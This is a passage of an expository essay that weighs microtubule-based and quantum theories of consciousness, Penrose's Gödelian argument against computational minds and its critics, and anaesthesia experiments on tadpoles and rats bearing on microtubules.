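Hameroff thinks that 10²⁷ may be too low, because dimers differ in more than one way. He lists 17 genetic varieties, 5 states of chemical modification and 2 of phosphorylation, and arrives at "22 or more" states per dimer. If these features vary independently, the numbers should be multiplied, giving 170 states, or about 7.4 bits. But a dimer's genetic variety is fixed when the cell makes it, so such differences could increase what a microtubule stores, but they add much less to the number of operations it performs each second.

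A short piece of the automaton would be easy to copy. A micrometre of microtubule has about 1,560 dimers, so at 10 megahertz it would make 1.56 × 10¹⁰ updates a second, which one ordinary graphics chip could handle. If the pattern of updates is all that matters, the chip would reproduce the mechanism, just as a simulated calculator produces real sums. But the theory doesn't explain why patterns in tubulin should be conscious if patterns in synapses are not, a problem Hameroff encountered before he read Penrose.

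### Memory written on the lattice

Cells constantly replace the receptors and channels at a synapse, yet memories can last a lifetime. Craddock and colleagues therefore proposed that memories are stored more durably, in the phosphate groups that CaMKII attaches to microtubules.

The evidence that the enzyme fits the microtubule wall comes from their computer models. The active enzyme and a hexagonal patch of tubulin dimers are both about 20 nm across, and positively charged areas on the enzyme's arms face negatively charged areas on the tubulin. The estimated attraction is 10 kT for one arm and up to 60 kT for all six, well above the energy of random thermal motion. The enzyme fits the A-lattice most closely, and its arms must flex slightly more to fit the B-lattice.

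Six arms that write one bit each can make 2⁶ = 64 different patterns. If a dimer can carry the phosphate on either of its halves, it has three states, and six dimers have 3⁶ = 729 patterns. In the B-lattice, the six arms can phosphorylate up to six of eight dimers. Eight dimers with three states each have 3⁸ = 6,561 patterns, and subtracting the 1,280 in which seven or eight dimers carry a phosphate leaves 5,281.

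One can't multiply these figures by the number of patches, because neighbouring patches share dimers. With one site per dimer, a micrometre of microtubule holds at most 1,560 bits, or about 200 ordinary bytes, and a neuron with a billion dimers holds about 125 megabytes. Craddock and colleagues calculate that writing bits to microtubules at the maximum rate throughout the brain would take about 2 per cent of the brain's energy.

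A good fit in a model doesn't show that the enzyme encodes information on microtubules in living neurons. In the experiment that Craddock and colleagues cite, CaMKII attached phosphates to loose tubulin, not to assembled tubes. This hindered the tubulin's assembly and kept it from binding one of the MAPs. The exact sites are unknown, and one candidate is buried between the two halves of the dimer, where the enzyme would have trouble reaching it.

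Tubulin also wears out. Craddock and colleagues suggest that long-term memories may pass from microtubules to neurofilaments, a more stable part of the cell's skeleton. In that case, microtubules would store the memories only temporarily.

The cell would also need a way to read the patterns. Craddock and colleagues suggest that phosphates determine where MAPs attach, which would affect the neuron's structure and its synapses. *Internal Clocks, mGluR7 and Microtubules* proposes that a protein complex called Dam1 slides along the tube and reads it like the head of a disk drive. But Dam1 is best known from yeast, and human cells use a different complex, Ska, for the same job in cell division. *Off the beaten track* lists the CaMKII idea among several hypotheses about memory that only further research can settle, but *Consciousness and spintronic coherence in microtubules* still relies on it.

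A phosphate group is either there or not, so a flash memory chip could store the same pattern. The chip would copy a memory mechanism, but people with severe amnesia are still conscious, so storing memories is not enough for consciousness.

### Quantum theories without gravity

Hameroff also co-wrote a quantum proposal that doesn't involve gravity, *Quantum optical coherence in cytoskeletal microtubules* (Jibu, Hagan and colleagues, 1994). It concerns the water inside the tube's hollow core, which is about 15 nm wide. Water molecules are dipoles, and Jibu and colleagues predicted that they would interact with light in two ways known from laser physics.

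The first is superradiance, in which excited molecules emit light together. An isolated molecule emits its light after an average time τ, but N molecules together can emit theirs in roughly τ/N. They release N times the energy in 1/N of the time, so the peak brightness grows as N². The second is self-induced transparency, in which a short, intense pulse passes through a material that would normally absorb it. The front of the pulse excites the molecules, and the back makes them return the energy. A microtubule with both properties could produce flashes of light and carry them without loss.

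Jibu and colleagues expect superradiance to be much faster than the thermal motion that would disrupt it. Roeloffs and Tuszynski (2026), in *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, cite estimates of about 0.2 trillionths of a second for the emission and 10 trillionths for thermal effects. But a flash that brief can't by itself account for a perception that lasts a tenth of a second, so the brain would need a long series of flashes and some way to connect them.

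The 1994 theory predicted superradiance from the water in the microtubule's core. The superradiance that experimenters have since reported came from tryptophan in the microtubule wall, so it doesn't confirm the theory's mechanism. *Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics* continues the work on water and adds vibrations to the model. A digital chip could simulate these flashes of light but not emit them, so a copy would need optical parts. Lasers already produce coherent light at room temperature. The theory doesn't explain why coherent light would be conscious in a microtubule when it presumably isn't in a laser.

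Roeloffs and Tuszynski say that experiments have not confirmed gravitational collapse, and propose ordinary decoherence in its place. In their theory, quantum states in microtubules last longer during fast, intuitive thinking, and self-evaluation cuts them short and makes thinking slower and more deliberate. A brain network active in self-reflection would affect the charges around the microtubules through its electric fields and calcium. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this whole chain.

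They draw partly on experiments in which formulas from quantum probability predicted people's decisions better when confidence was low, and classical formulas did better when it was high. As they point out, these results don't show that anything in the brain is in a quantum state. An ordinary computer can evaluate both sets of formulas, so it could imitate the decisions, but copying the proposed mechanism would need quantum hardware with adjustable decoherence.

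They also cite an argument that the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, could not get its computing capacity inside neurons from classical processes. The argument supports quantum processing only if the brain has that capacity. The cavity model of Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos also leaves out gravity. *On the potential of microtubules for scalable quantum computation* treats each dimer as a quantum system that can have more than two levels.

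### Nested rhythms

Under Bandyopadhyay's theory, a copy would need to reproduce a set of rhythms. *Fractal, Scale Free Electromagnetic Resonance of a Single Brain Extracted Microtubule Nanowire* (2020), from his group, reports resonances in single tubulin proteins, in microtubules and in the first part of a neuron's axon. In each, the group describes three frequency bands, each with three smaller bands inside it, a pattern it calls a "triplet of triplets".

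The microtubule bands lie at about 10 to 100 kilohertz, 8 to 240 megahertz and 7 to 13 gigahertz. But the researchers describe three peaks in the lowest band, eight in the middle and two in the highest, so the pattern of threes depends partly on how one groups the peaks.

Supporters call this structure a time crystal. An ordinary crystal's atoms form a pattern that repeats in space, while a time crystal's pattern also repeats in time, according to an article in IAI News. One can picture a clock with smaller, faster clocks inside it. Physicists usually use the term more strictly, for a system of many particles that settles into a different rhythm from the one driving it, such as one cycle for every two pushes. The system must also keep that rhythm when the pushes are slightly off. A set of nested rhythms doesn't necessarily meet that definition.

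The title of *A Self-Operating Time Crystal Model of the Human Brain* asks whether an arrangement of clocks alone could replace all the brain's hardware. Recent accounts of Orch OR also include these rhythms. A March 2026 Mindplex article, *Scientists Propose ‘Fractal Time Crystals’ Inside Cells, Reviving Quantum Theory of Consciousness*, reported on a paper in which Hameroff, Bandyopadhyay and Dante Lauretta developed the idea further.

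Nested rhythms don't require a quantum state. A bell resonates at several frequencies, and ordinary brain recordings show fast waves nested within slow ones. Electronic oscillators cover the kilohertz, megahertz and gigahertz ranges, so a chip could probably match the frequencies. It is less clear whether matching them would be enough, because the theory doesn't specify which other features of a microtubule's electric field a copy would need.

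Bandyopadhyay has also worked on an organic computer. In *Brain jelly based super computer*, he says that this computer is not a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of step-by-step computation. He argues that it needs no algorithm and that its contents are too interconnected to separate into pieces. But even if nobody programmed a machine, a program may still be able to calculate everything it does. For example, a pendulum clock has no algorithm, yet a computer can predict its motion to any desired accuracy.

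### One state for one experience

When you look at a red apple, different neurons represent its colour and its shape, but you have a single experience of something red and round. The question of how this happens is called the binding problem. Wiest argues that no classical system can produce a single experience like this, which would mean that no digital computer could either.

He assumes that conscious experiences are wholes and that they influence behaviour as wholes. In classical physics, he says, only the parts have effects. The air molecules in a tornado act on their immediate neighbours, so someone who tracked every molecule could predict all the damage without using the idea of a tornado. On this view, a classical brain contains no real whole that could correspond to an experience.

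Entangled systems are different. Suppose that two dimers, each with states 0 and 1, are in the joint state 01 + 10 (leaving out a constant factor). If each dimer had a state of its own, a0 + b1 and c0 + d1, the joint state would be

(a0 + b1)(c0 + d1) = ac·00 + ad·01 + bc·10 + bd·11.

To get 01 + 10, ac and bd must be zero, while ad and bc must not be. But if ac is zero, then a or c is zero, which makes ad or bc zero too. No choice of numbers works, so neither dimer has a state of its own. John Bell proved that entangled particles can show correlations that no theory based on separate, local parts can explain, and experimenters have measured these correlations over distances of kilometres.

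Wiest says that this unity has physical consequences only when the state collapses. His theory therefore needs collapse to be a real event, but he writes that another collapse theory could replace Penrose's gravitational one if experiments rule it out. A builder might then not need to displace mass, but would have to meet the replacement theory's conditions.

The physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of quantum theories of the brain, denies that there is a binding problem. He points out that even in classical physics a guitar string's vibration involves the whole string, and he thinks thoughts are likewise patterns spread over many neurons. Wiest replies that one can always describe the string piece by piece, so the vibration is a whole only for an observer who chooses to see it that way.

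Wiest's conclusion follows only if a whole that we can explain through its parts has no real effects of its own. But a tornado flattens houses, even if a complete description could leave out the word "tornado". Functionalists reject Wiest's assumption. They hold that an experience is unified if its parts work together in the right way, for example if the colour and shape of the apple jointly guide your hand.

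Guevara, Mateos and Pérez Velázquez (2020), in *Consciousness as an Emergent Phenomenon*, suggest that strong correlations matter and may be classical or quantum. They measure the complexity of brain recordings as S = ln Ω, where Ω is the number of ways to arrange a given number of links between electrodes. With 10 electrodes there are 45 possible links. If all 45 are present, only one arrangement is possible and S is zero, but 22 links can be arranged in about 4 trillion ways. Recordings from awake people came close to the maximum, while those from deep sleep, coma and epileptic seizures scored lower. This ties the unity of experience to something measurable that doesn't require entanglement, though it doesn't explain why correlated activity should be felt.

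Chalmers has raised two other objections to theories like Wiest's. One is that the structure of our experience doesn't seem to match the detailed physical structure of the brain. Wiest answers that calcium carries the pattern of neural activity into the microtubules, where the pattern of entanglement comes to match it. So far this is only an outline, with no worked example that matches a particular experience to a quantum state.

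The other objection is that, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the whole universe is one entangled state, which leaves no obvious boundary between one mind and another. Wiest proposes that each brain averages out its irrelevant entanglements with the outside world. But entanglement with stray molecules causes decoherence, and more molecules make it worse. His theory therefore needs isolation from the surroundings, as Orch OR does.

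Even if Wiest is right about entanglement, its link to experience is an added assumption. Like Hameroff and Penrose, he assumes that matter has a basic mental property, and he concedes that we may still be able to imagine a physically identical brain without any experience.

### How the theories compare

| Theory | Does it need a quantum state? | Does it need gravitational collapse? | Could ordinary electronics supply the mechanism? |
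|---|---|---|---|
| Orch OR, from Hameroff and Penrose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microtubule automata, as Hameroff describes them | No | No | Yes |
| CaMKII memory, from Craddock and colleagues | No | No | Yes, but it is only a memory mechanism |
| Superradiance in water, from Jibu and colleagues | Yes | No | No, but optical parts might |
| Switching by decoherence, from Roeloffs and Tuszynski | Yes | No | No, though it could imitate the decisions |
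| Nested resonances, from Bandyopadhyay's group | Not clearly | No, except as part of Orch OR | Probably, if matching the rhythms is enough |
| Collective quantum state, from Wiest | Yes | No, but it needs some form of real collapse | No |

Suppose engineers build a chip that runs the correct automaton rule for every dimer in a microtubule, and add oscillators that match the frequencies Bandyopadhyay's group reports. If the automaton theory is right, the chip has the whole mechanism. If the nested-resonance theory is right, the chip may have the whole mechanism. According to Wiest, and to Hameroff and Penrose, the chip has none of the mechanism, because its bits are never in a shared superposition.

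On Wiest's theory, a quantum computer that entangles a thousand qubits and then measures them might produce a unified experience, provided that the measurement causes a real collapse and the qubits hold suitably organised information. On Hameroff and Penrose's theory, it would probably produce no more than proto-experience, because the qubits displace very little mass and nearly all the mass that triggers the collapse would be in the measuring equipment.

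## Whether a computer could do the job

If running the right program were enough to produce consciousness, nobody would need tubulin, entanglement or displaced mass, because ordinary computers already run programs. Penrose has argued since 1989 that no program is enough. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, lists the four positions that Penrose distinguishes in his second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994):

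- A: All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation produces awareness.
- B: Awareness comes from the brain's physical action. A computer can simulate that action, but the simulation isn't aware.
- C: Awareness comes from physical action that a computer can't even simulate properly.
- D: No scientific account can explain awareness.

Penrose holds position C. Under A, software is enough for consciousness, while B and C both require special hardware. Under B, a computer could act exactly like a person and feel nothing, but under C its behaviour would eventually differ from a person's.

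### What Gödel proved

Some programs never stop. A program that looks for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run for ever, because two even numbers always add up to an even number. For other programs, it is much harder to tell whether they will stop.

Suppose A is a procedure for checking statements of this kind. Given program number q and an input n, A halts only if it has concluded that program q never stops on n. A is *sound*, meaning that this conclusion is never wrong, though A may run forever without reaching one. C_q(n) denotes program q running on n.

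Now give A the same number twice. A(n, n) is a computation that depends on one number, so it must appear somewhere in the list of programs, say as program k:

A(n, n) = C_k(n), and therefore A(k, k) = C_k(k).

If A(k, k) halted, that would mean C_k(k) never halts. But the two are the same computation, so A would be wrong. Since A is sound, A(k, k) never halts. We have therefore shown that C_k(k) never halts, which A can't establish.

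In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman explains how close this is to the theorem Gödel published in 1931. Gödel's version concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could check every proof. If such a system F includes ordinary arithmetic, one can write a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then G(F) is true and F can't prove it. G(F) is also equivalent to the statement that F is consistent, so no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

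### Penrose's argument in steps

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published an argument against mechanical minds from Gödel's theorem in 1961. Penrose's version, including the physics he adds, goes roughly like this:

1. For any sound procedure that settles statements about programs that never stop, there is a true statement it can't establish.
2. A mathematician who knows that the procedure is sound can see that the statement is true.
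3. Mathematicians therefore don't rely on any procedure that they could know to be sound.
4. They don't rely on an unsound procedure, or on one whose soundness they couldn't know, so mathematical understanding isn't computation.
5. Mathematicians are physical objects, so something in their brains does what no computer can simulate.
6. Known physics contains no such process, but it has no accepted account of how quantum states collapse. A new, non-computable law must be at work there.

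The first step is a theorem, but Feferman found several slips in Penrose's account of the logic around it. For instance, Penrose wrote that a consistent system stays consistent if one adds its Gödel sentence as an axiom. Feferman's counterexample is ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent, because arithmetic can't disprove the axiom, but it becomes inconsistent if one adds the statement that it is consistent. Penrose (1996) accepted Feferman's corrections in a reply to nine critics, and Feferman agrees that the slips don't by themselves refute the argument.

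Even hostile reviewers accept that mathematicians don't use a procedure they could know to be sound. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995), in his review *Shadows of the mind*, grants this claim on "not unreasonable assumptions", and Chalmers thinks the claim is correct. They disagree with Penrose at the fourth step of his argument.

### A program too long to check

Putnam asks us to imagine a program that fills a volume the size of the New York telephone book. It produces all the proofs that an ideal mathematician could produce, and only those. We could recognise each proof as valid when we saw it, yet be unable to tell from the code that the program would never produce an invalid one. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a program. According to Putnam, Penrose considers programs simple enough to grasp and programs too long to write down, but misses those in between.

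Penrose argued that we could check a formal system piece by piece and see that each axiom was true, and that it would be strange if our reasoning relied on rules we found dubious. Chalmers answers that a brain simulation or a neural network isn't made up of axioms and rules. One can convert it into that form, but a single "rule" may then be as complicated as the whole network.

One of Penrose's two main replies is about evolution. He argues that our ancestors had no use for advanced set theory, so natural selection can't have given them an algorithm for it. It must have favoured a general capacity to understand, which we now apply to mathematics. Penrose made this case at a symposium in 2016, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded in *Can computers become conscious?* that claims that something couldn't have evolved have a poor record in biology. The argument also doesn't establish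 Penrose's conclusion, because the general capacity that selection may well have favoured could itself be an algorithm, unless the Gödel argument has already shown otherwise.

The other reply concerns machines that learn. Penrose accepts that training might produce a program of unimaginable complexity, but he argues that the engineers would know the training procedure and could use it to construct the formal system behind the machine's mathematics. However, they could construct that system without knowing that it is sound. A short training program can produce a network about which nobody can prove anything useful, and Putnam's objection applies to that network just as it does to the telephone book.

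### Whether we know that we are consistent

In 1950 Alan Turing thought it was enough to answer that mathematicians make mistakes too, and that nobody had shown an intelligent machine would have to be infallible. Putnam adds that Gödel's theorem doesn't cover a program that sometimes withdraws what it has "proved".

Aaronson says he judges whether formal systems are consistent by trial and error. He is very confident that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and the standard axioms of set theory seem consistent to him too. He has no idea whether set theory with one especially strong extra axiom is consistent. A computer could make the same sort of guesses. Experts can be wrong about the consistency of even their own systems, as the logician Gottlob Frege was when he built a system for set theory that turned out to be inconsistent.

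Penrose replies that such errors are correctable. His argument is about what mathematicians can see in principle, and he asks how computers could even strive towards an ideal that is beyond computation.

In one sense, a computer can easily sort all programs into those that stop and those that run for ever, although no program can do so correctly if each answer must be final. The computer can start by labelling every program as running for ever, run them all a little at a time, and change the label of any that stops. Every label is eventually correct and stays correct, but there is no guarantee that a particular "runs for ever" label is final. Mathematicians who correct one another's errors may be in the same position. Putnam points out that a description of an ideal mathematician is a standard to aim at, and that physics has to account only for what actual brains do.

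*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which Chalmers considers much better than the first and Penrose calls the book's central new argument. Suppose a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning, or "I am F" for short. Let F′ be F with the added assumption "I am F". I trust my reasoning, so if I am F, then F is sound and so is F′. On that assumption, I can see that the Gödel sentence G(F′) is true. But F′ covers everything I can work out on that assumption, and F′ can't prove G(F′). So I am not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

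This argument doesn't require anyone to inspect F, so the telephone book objection doesn't apply. Chalmers objects instead to the premise "I trust my reasoning". Using an idea from Daryl McCullough, another of the reviewers, he shows that any reasoner that is certain it is consistent ends up in a contradiction, whether or not it is a computer. The proof uses the sentence G, "I do not believe G".

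1. If I believed G, I would know that I believed it. I would also believe what G says, which is that I don't. My beliefs would be inconsistent.
2. I am certain that my beliefs are consistent, so I don't believe G.
3. That is exactly what G says. I have therefore proved G, and I believe it.
4. So my beliefs are inconsistent after all.

Since the contradiction arises without any assumption about computers, Chalmers concludes that we may be consistent but can't be certain that we are. Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford similarly objected in 1998 that to know a Gödel sentence is true, one must first know that the system is consistent, and people can't prove this about themselves.

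Penrose answers that one must limit what the reasoner may assert. A being that announces every true statement of the form "this program never stops", and nothing else, can without contradiction privately hold that it is always right, because it may not announce "I do not believe G".

This reply shows that a mind which isn't a computer could trust itself completely. But for a computer, "my program never outputs G" *is* a statement about a computation that never stops, so the limit doesn't remove the contradiction. Penrose could take that difference as a sign that we aren't computers, but only if we really have that complete certainty. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a computer that does mathematics soundly and is merely very confident that it does. Neither Penrose nor I can tell by reflecting on our own reasoning whether we are that kind of computer or a mind that isn't a computer and can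 trust itself completely.

Gödel was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture that Feferman quotes, he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that are absolutely unsolvable. Penrose needs to rule out the second possibility. Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. He says mathematicians reach proofs through insight and inspiration, not by working through every possible proof in order. But he also says the Gödel argument does nothing to strengthen his view.

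### From mathematics to physics

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that even if mathematical understanding were non-computable, we could conclude nothing about physics from it. A person says and does only a finite number of things in a lifetime, so some program could reproduce all of them.

Penrose replies that such a program would be an impossibly long list of canned answers. If a questioner chooses between just two questions at each turn, 300 turns allow 2³⁰⁰ conversations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Whoever wrote the list would also have to know the right answers, so the understanding would be the programmer's. These objections rule out a list, but not a program that works out its answers as it goes along. Penrose's only argument against that kind of program is the Gödel argument.

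The last step, to quantum collapse, is more a proposal than a deduction. Ordinary quantum randomness wouldn't help, because a computer attached to a Geiger counter has that too. Penrose thinks the non-computability lies mainly in which of the superposed states results from the collapse, rather than in when the collapse happens. He calls his reasons for expecting this "far from conclusive", and a closely related collapse model by the physicist Lajos Diósi is purely random. He also doesn't think anyone could observe non-computability directly. Physicists call Newton's theory deterministic because its equations are deterministic and the theory has passed other tests. Penrose expects to learn that nature is non-computable in the same indirect way, once someone has found the right theory.

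That theory would have to be a strange one. An "oracle" is a hypothetical device that always determines correctly whether a given program will stop, which no ordinary computer can do. The construction used against procedure A also works against computers with oracles, and against computers with stronger oracles that determine whether programs using the weaker ones will stop. Penrose accepts that his argument rules out all of these as models of the mind, and says that even more powerful machines may be ruled out too.

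If a Gödel-style argument defeats every system that we can describe exactly, it may also defeat whatever exact law Penrose hopes to find in quantum collapse. Aaronson objects instead that a computer with an oracle for uncomputable problems seems just as robotic as one without, so he doesn't see how the ability to solve such problems would make consciousness less mysterious.

### Why a quantum computer doesn't escape

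A standard quantum computer uses superposition and entanglement, but it isn't the machine Penrose wants, because a classical computer can calculate everything the quantum computer does.

Take one qubit in the state a0 + b1. A common operation on it replaces the two numbers by

a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (a − b)/√2.

If the qubit starts with a = 1 and b = 0, the operation changes both numbers to 1/√2, and a measurement then gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying the operation again before measuring returns a to 1 and b to 0. A laptop can do this simple arithmetic to any desired precision. To simulate the measurement, it squares the sizes of a and b and picks 0 or 1 at random with those probabilities.

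Simulating qubits on a classical computer is difficult because of the amount of arithmetic. Describing two qubits takes four numbers, describing three takes eight, and describing n takes 2ⁿ. Fifty qubits take about 10¹⁵ numbers, or some 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. For a few hundred qubits, the observable universe doesn't contain enough matter to store the numbers. This is why people build quantum computers, which can solve certain problems far faster than any known classical method.

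A problem is non-computable if no algorithm can solve it, even with unlimited time and memory, so a faster computer doesn't help. A classical machine with those resources can simulate any quantum computation, so a quantum computer can't determine which programs will stop either. The construction with procedure A applies to quantum computers unchanged.

Aaronson argues that, as far as anyone knows, a Turing machine, given random numbers if necessary, can simulate the known laws of physics to any desired precision. A process that no computer could simulate would require new laws, and he credits Penrose with seeing this. If Penrose's collapse is real, it should also occur in a quantum computer's qubits. But the designers of quantum computers assume the standard rules of quantum mechanics, so the machines' programs would not use any non-computable choice involved in the collapse.

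### The case for software

If the Gödel argument fails, position C loses its main support, but B could still be true. Consciousness might need a particular physical process even if a computer can simulate that process perfectly. Functionalists reject both positions and hold that copying microtubules is unnecessary.

Their best-known thought experiment, which Aaronson presents as his colleagues' argument, replaces your neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every signal as the neurons did. Your behaviour never changes, so at the end you still say that you taste coffee and feel pain. It is hard to say which chip could have ended the experience. If the experience faded gradually, you would still sincerely report vivid experiences that you no longer had.

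Penrose can reject the set-up. If non-computable collapses affect when a neuron fires, no digital chip can do what the neuron did, and your behaviour would eventually change. Someone who holds B can't say this and has to accept that the experience could disappear while everything you say and do stays the same.

They can still reply that a simulated process need not have the effects of the real one, just as a simulated refrigerator cools no milk. The philosopher John Searle is the best-known defender of this view, and attributes consciousness to the brain's biological "causal powers". Aaronson thinks this only renames the problem, like explaining a sleeping pill by its power to cause sleep. He argues that anyone who thinks a brain differs from a computer with the same behaviour should say what the difference is, and he admires Penrose as almost the only sceptic who has tried.

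Proposing a process doesn't show that consciousness depends on it. The hard problem remains, and Chalmers thinks that appealing to quantum events in microtubules does no more to solve it than appealing to computation. He thinks the right computation would produce consciousness, but that no computational or physical account alone would explain why.

Functionalists also have more to explain, because "the right computation" is no more fully specified than "orchestrated collapse." Aaronson asks whether a program would be conscious if people carried it out by passing slips of paper, or if it ran in encrypted form with the only key in another galaxy. If a machine runs the code three times to guard against errors, are there three minds?

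These puzzles lead Aaronson to a tentative idea, which he calls "pretty crazy". We can copy and rerun a program, but under the laws of physics nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. He suggests that a conscious being may have to keep amplifying tiny physical details that have gone unmeasured since the early universe, so that nobody could copy or predict it. A digital computer might then not be conscious, and neither would any system while it is in a controlled, isolated superposition. Orch OR requires such a superposition leading up to a conscious moment, so on Aaronson's picture a device built to Penrose and Hameroff's specification would have no experience during that phase.

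### Machines that aren't computers

*Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995) summarises Penrose's two books as saying that nobody can construct an artificial mind without new physics. McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, opposed the argument, but his summary does not rule out an artificial mind that uses the new physics.

The argument is directed against computation, not against things that people make. Penrose says that natural selection could have used non-computable ingredients provided they already existed in nature. If so, they are available to engineers too. Orch OR also doesn't restrict conscious moments to brains, as the neutron-star example showed.

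Penrose is also less attached to position B than one might expect. He says that, as a scientist, he would suspect that any system that fully reproduced the outward effects of consciousness was conscious. But he says a computer could not pass such a test, because sensitive enough questioning would expose its lack of understanding. His example is a set of chess problems by William Hartston and David Norwood. Some were easy for people and hard for computers, while others were the reverse, and the results separated people from computers almost completely. But those were the chess programs of the early 1990s, and a weakness in one generation of programs is little evidence of what programs can do in principle.

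A builder who accepts Penrose's argument may try to make a conscious device, but can't yet design one from first principles, because nobody has written down the law it would depend on. The builder could still copy the brain's material and arrangement as closely as possible and hope that the unknown law makes the copy conscious, much as bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was.

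## Whether anaesthetics show that microtubules matter

Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, draws on anaesthesia to argue that the brain uses the mechanism. If we knew which part of a neuron an anaesthetic gas disturbs when it removes consciousness, we might know which part consciousness depends on.

Hameroff proposes that anaesthetics act mainly on microtubules. Orch OR predicts that the gases work by disturbing a quantum state there. A link between microtubules and anaesthesia is not enough to show this, because microtubules might not be the main target, and even if they are, the effect could be entirely classical. Anyone trying to build the mechanism in hardware therefore needs evidence that anaesthetics work by disturbing a quantum state in microtubules.

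### Olive oil and the search for one target

Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that an anaesthetic's potency rises with its solubility in olive oil. Anaesthetists measure potency by the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients or animals no longer move in response to a painful stimulus. A low MAC means a potent gas. If λ is the gas's concentration in oil divided by its concentration in the air above the oil, the Meyer–Overton correlation is roughly

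MAC × λ ≈ constant.

A gas that dissolves a hundred times better in oil therefore works at about a hundredth of the concentration. The product on the left is also the gas's concentration in the oil, so every anaesthetic takes effect when about the same amount has dissolved in something oily.

Anaesthetic molecules have little in common. They range from single xenon atoms to steroids with 56 atoms, as Craddock, Kurian and colleagues (2017) point out in *Anesthetic Alterations of Collective Terahertz Oscillations in Tubulin Correlate with Clinical Potency*. No single binding site would fit such different molecules. The gases probably bind through London forces, weak attractions that arise when a brief shift of electrons in one molecule induces a matching shift in its neighbour.

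Researchers first suspected that anaesthetics act on the fatty membrane around each neuron. But some anaesthetics come in mirror-image forms that differ in potency, which a plain fat can't explain. Alcohols also stop working as anaesthetics beyond a certain chain length, although they still dissolve well in oil. Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed in the 1980s that oily pockets inside proteins fit the correlation between an anaesthetic's potency and its solubility in oil as well as membranes do.

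Tubulin has pockets of this kind, lined with the same rings in which Orch OR places its quantum states, and Sergi and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that anaesthetics act there. But many other proteins have such pockets too. At clinical doses, the anaesthetic halothane binds to about 70 different proteins in neurons, about half in membranes and half in the cell's interior. We can use the correlation to decide what kind of pocket to look for, but not to identify the protein that contains it.

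Defenders of the theory argue by elimination that the pocket is in tubulin. Wiest gives two reasons to expect a single target. The dose of a given gas needed for anaesthesia hardly varies between species, although their ion channels differ a great deal. Doses of different gases also add up. Half a dose of isoflurane plus half a dose of cyclopropane makes a full dose, even though isoflurane strongly boosts the GABA-A receptor and cyclopropane barely affects it. In 2008 Edmond Eger and colleagues reviewed the known receptors and channels and concluded that none of them, alone or in combination, explained this pattern, but they did not rule out microtubules.

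Even if nobody has ruled out microtubules, they still need evidence of their own. Eger's team was trying to explain why anaesthetised animals lie still, because MAC measures whether they move. Movement depends largely on the spinal cord, and patients usually lose consciousness at a lower dose than the one that stops them moving. How anaesthetics prevent movement is a real puzzle, but it bears only indirectly on consciousness.

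### Drugs that change microtubules

If anaesthetics act on microtubules, a drug that changes microtubules should change the dose of anaesthetic an animal needs.

The oldest finding concerns the reverse effect, that of anaesthetics on microtubules. In 1968 Anthony Allison and John Nunn showed that halothane makes microtubules fall apart, but only at about five times the MAC, so a surgical patient's microtubules stay intact. This is compatible with Orch OR, which only requires the gas to dampen a state inside an intact microtubule. For the same reason, the 1968 result doesn't support the theory.

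Anaesthetics do have milder effects on microtubules at ordinary doses. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes an experiment on mice in which sevoflurane added phosphate groups to tau, a protein that steadies microtubules in neurons. The change was still present an hour after the anaesthesia, when the mice would normally have been awake, so it probably did not make them unconscious.

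Better evidence comes from a 2013 tadpole study by Emerson, Weiser and colleagues, *Direct modulation of microtubule stability contributes to anthracene general anesthesia*. They gave albino tadpoles an anaesthetic that binds permanently to its target under ultraviolet light. When they shone the light on the forebrain, the tadpoles stopped moving. The drug had bound to the protein β-tubulin. In a dish, a close relative of the drug interfered with microtubule assembly, much as colchicine does.

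The team then soaked tadpoles for an hour in epothilone D or discodermolide, two drugs that stabilise microtubules. These tadpoles needed significantly more of the anaesthetic before they stopped moving. Epothilone D also weakened the effect of allopregnanolone, a steroid anaesthetic. This is good evidence that microtubules contribute to the effect of anthracene compounds in tadpoles. But surgeons don't use anthracenes, and a drug that hinders microtubule assembly could immobilise a tadpole mechanically.

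#### Rats and epothilone B

Wiest's laboratory tested isoflurane, an anaesthetic used in surgery, in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers put eight male rats in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane and timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex. An experimenter turned each rat on its back and counted it as unconscious if it failed to get all four paws on the floor within 30 seconds. Each rat had three to six sessions before an injection of epothilone B and eight to eleven after it. The people doing the timing did not know when the drug replaced the dummy injection.

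After receiving the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight rats took longer. Khan and colleagues conclude that isoflurane causes unconsciousness at least partly by binding to microtubules.

However, every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, and animals can become tolerant to isoflurane with repeated exposure. From pairs of sessions two days apart, the team estimated that tolerance added 2.5 seconds a day, or 40 seconds over 16 days, which they consider too little to explain the 69-second delay. But the confidence interval for the daily figure runs from −10.5 to 14.5 seconds, or −168 to 232 seconds over 16 days, so tolerance could explain the whole delay. When the team left out eight outlying measurements, the interval for the drug's effect shrank to between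 13 and 43 seconds, which includes their 40-second estimate for tolerance.

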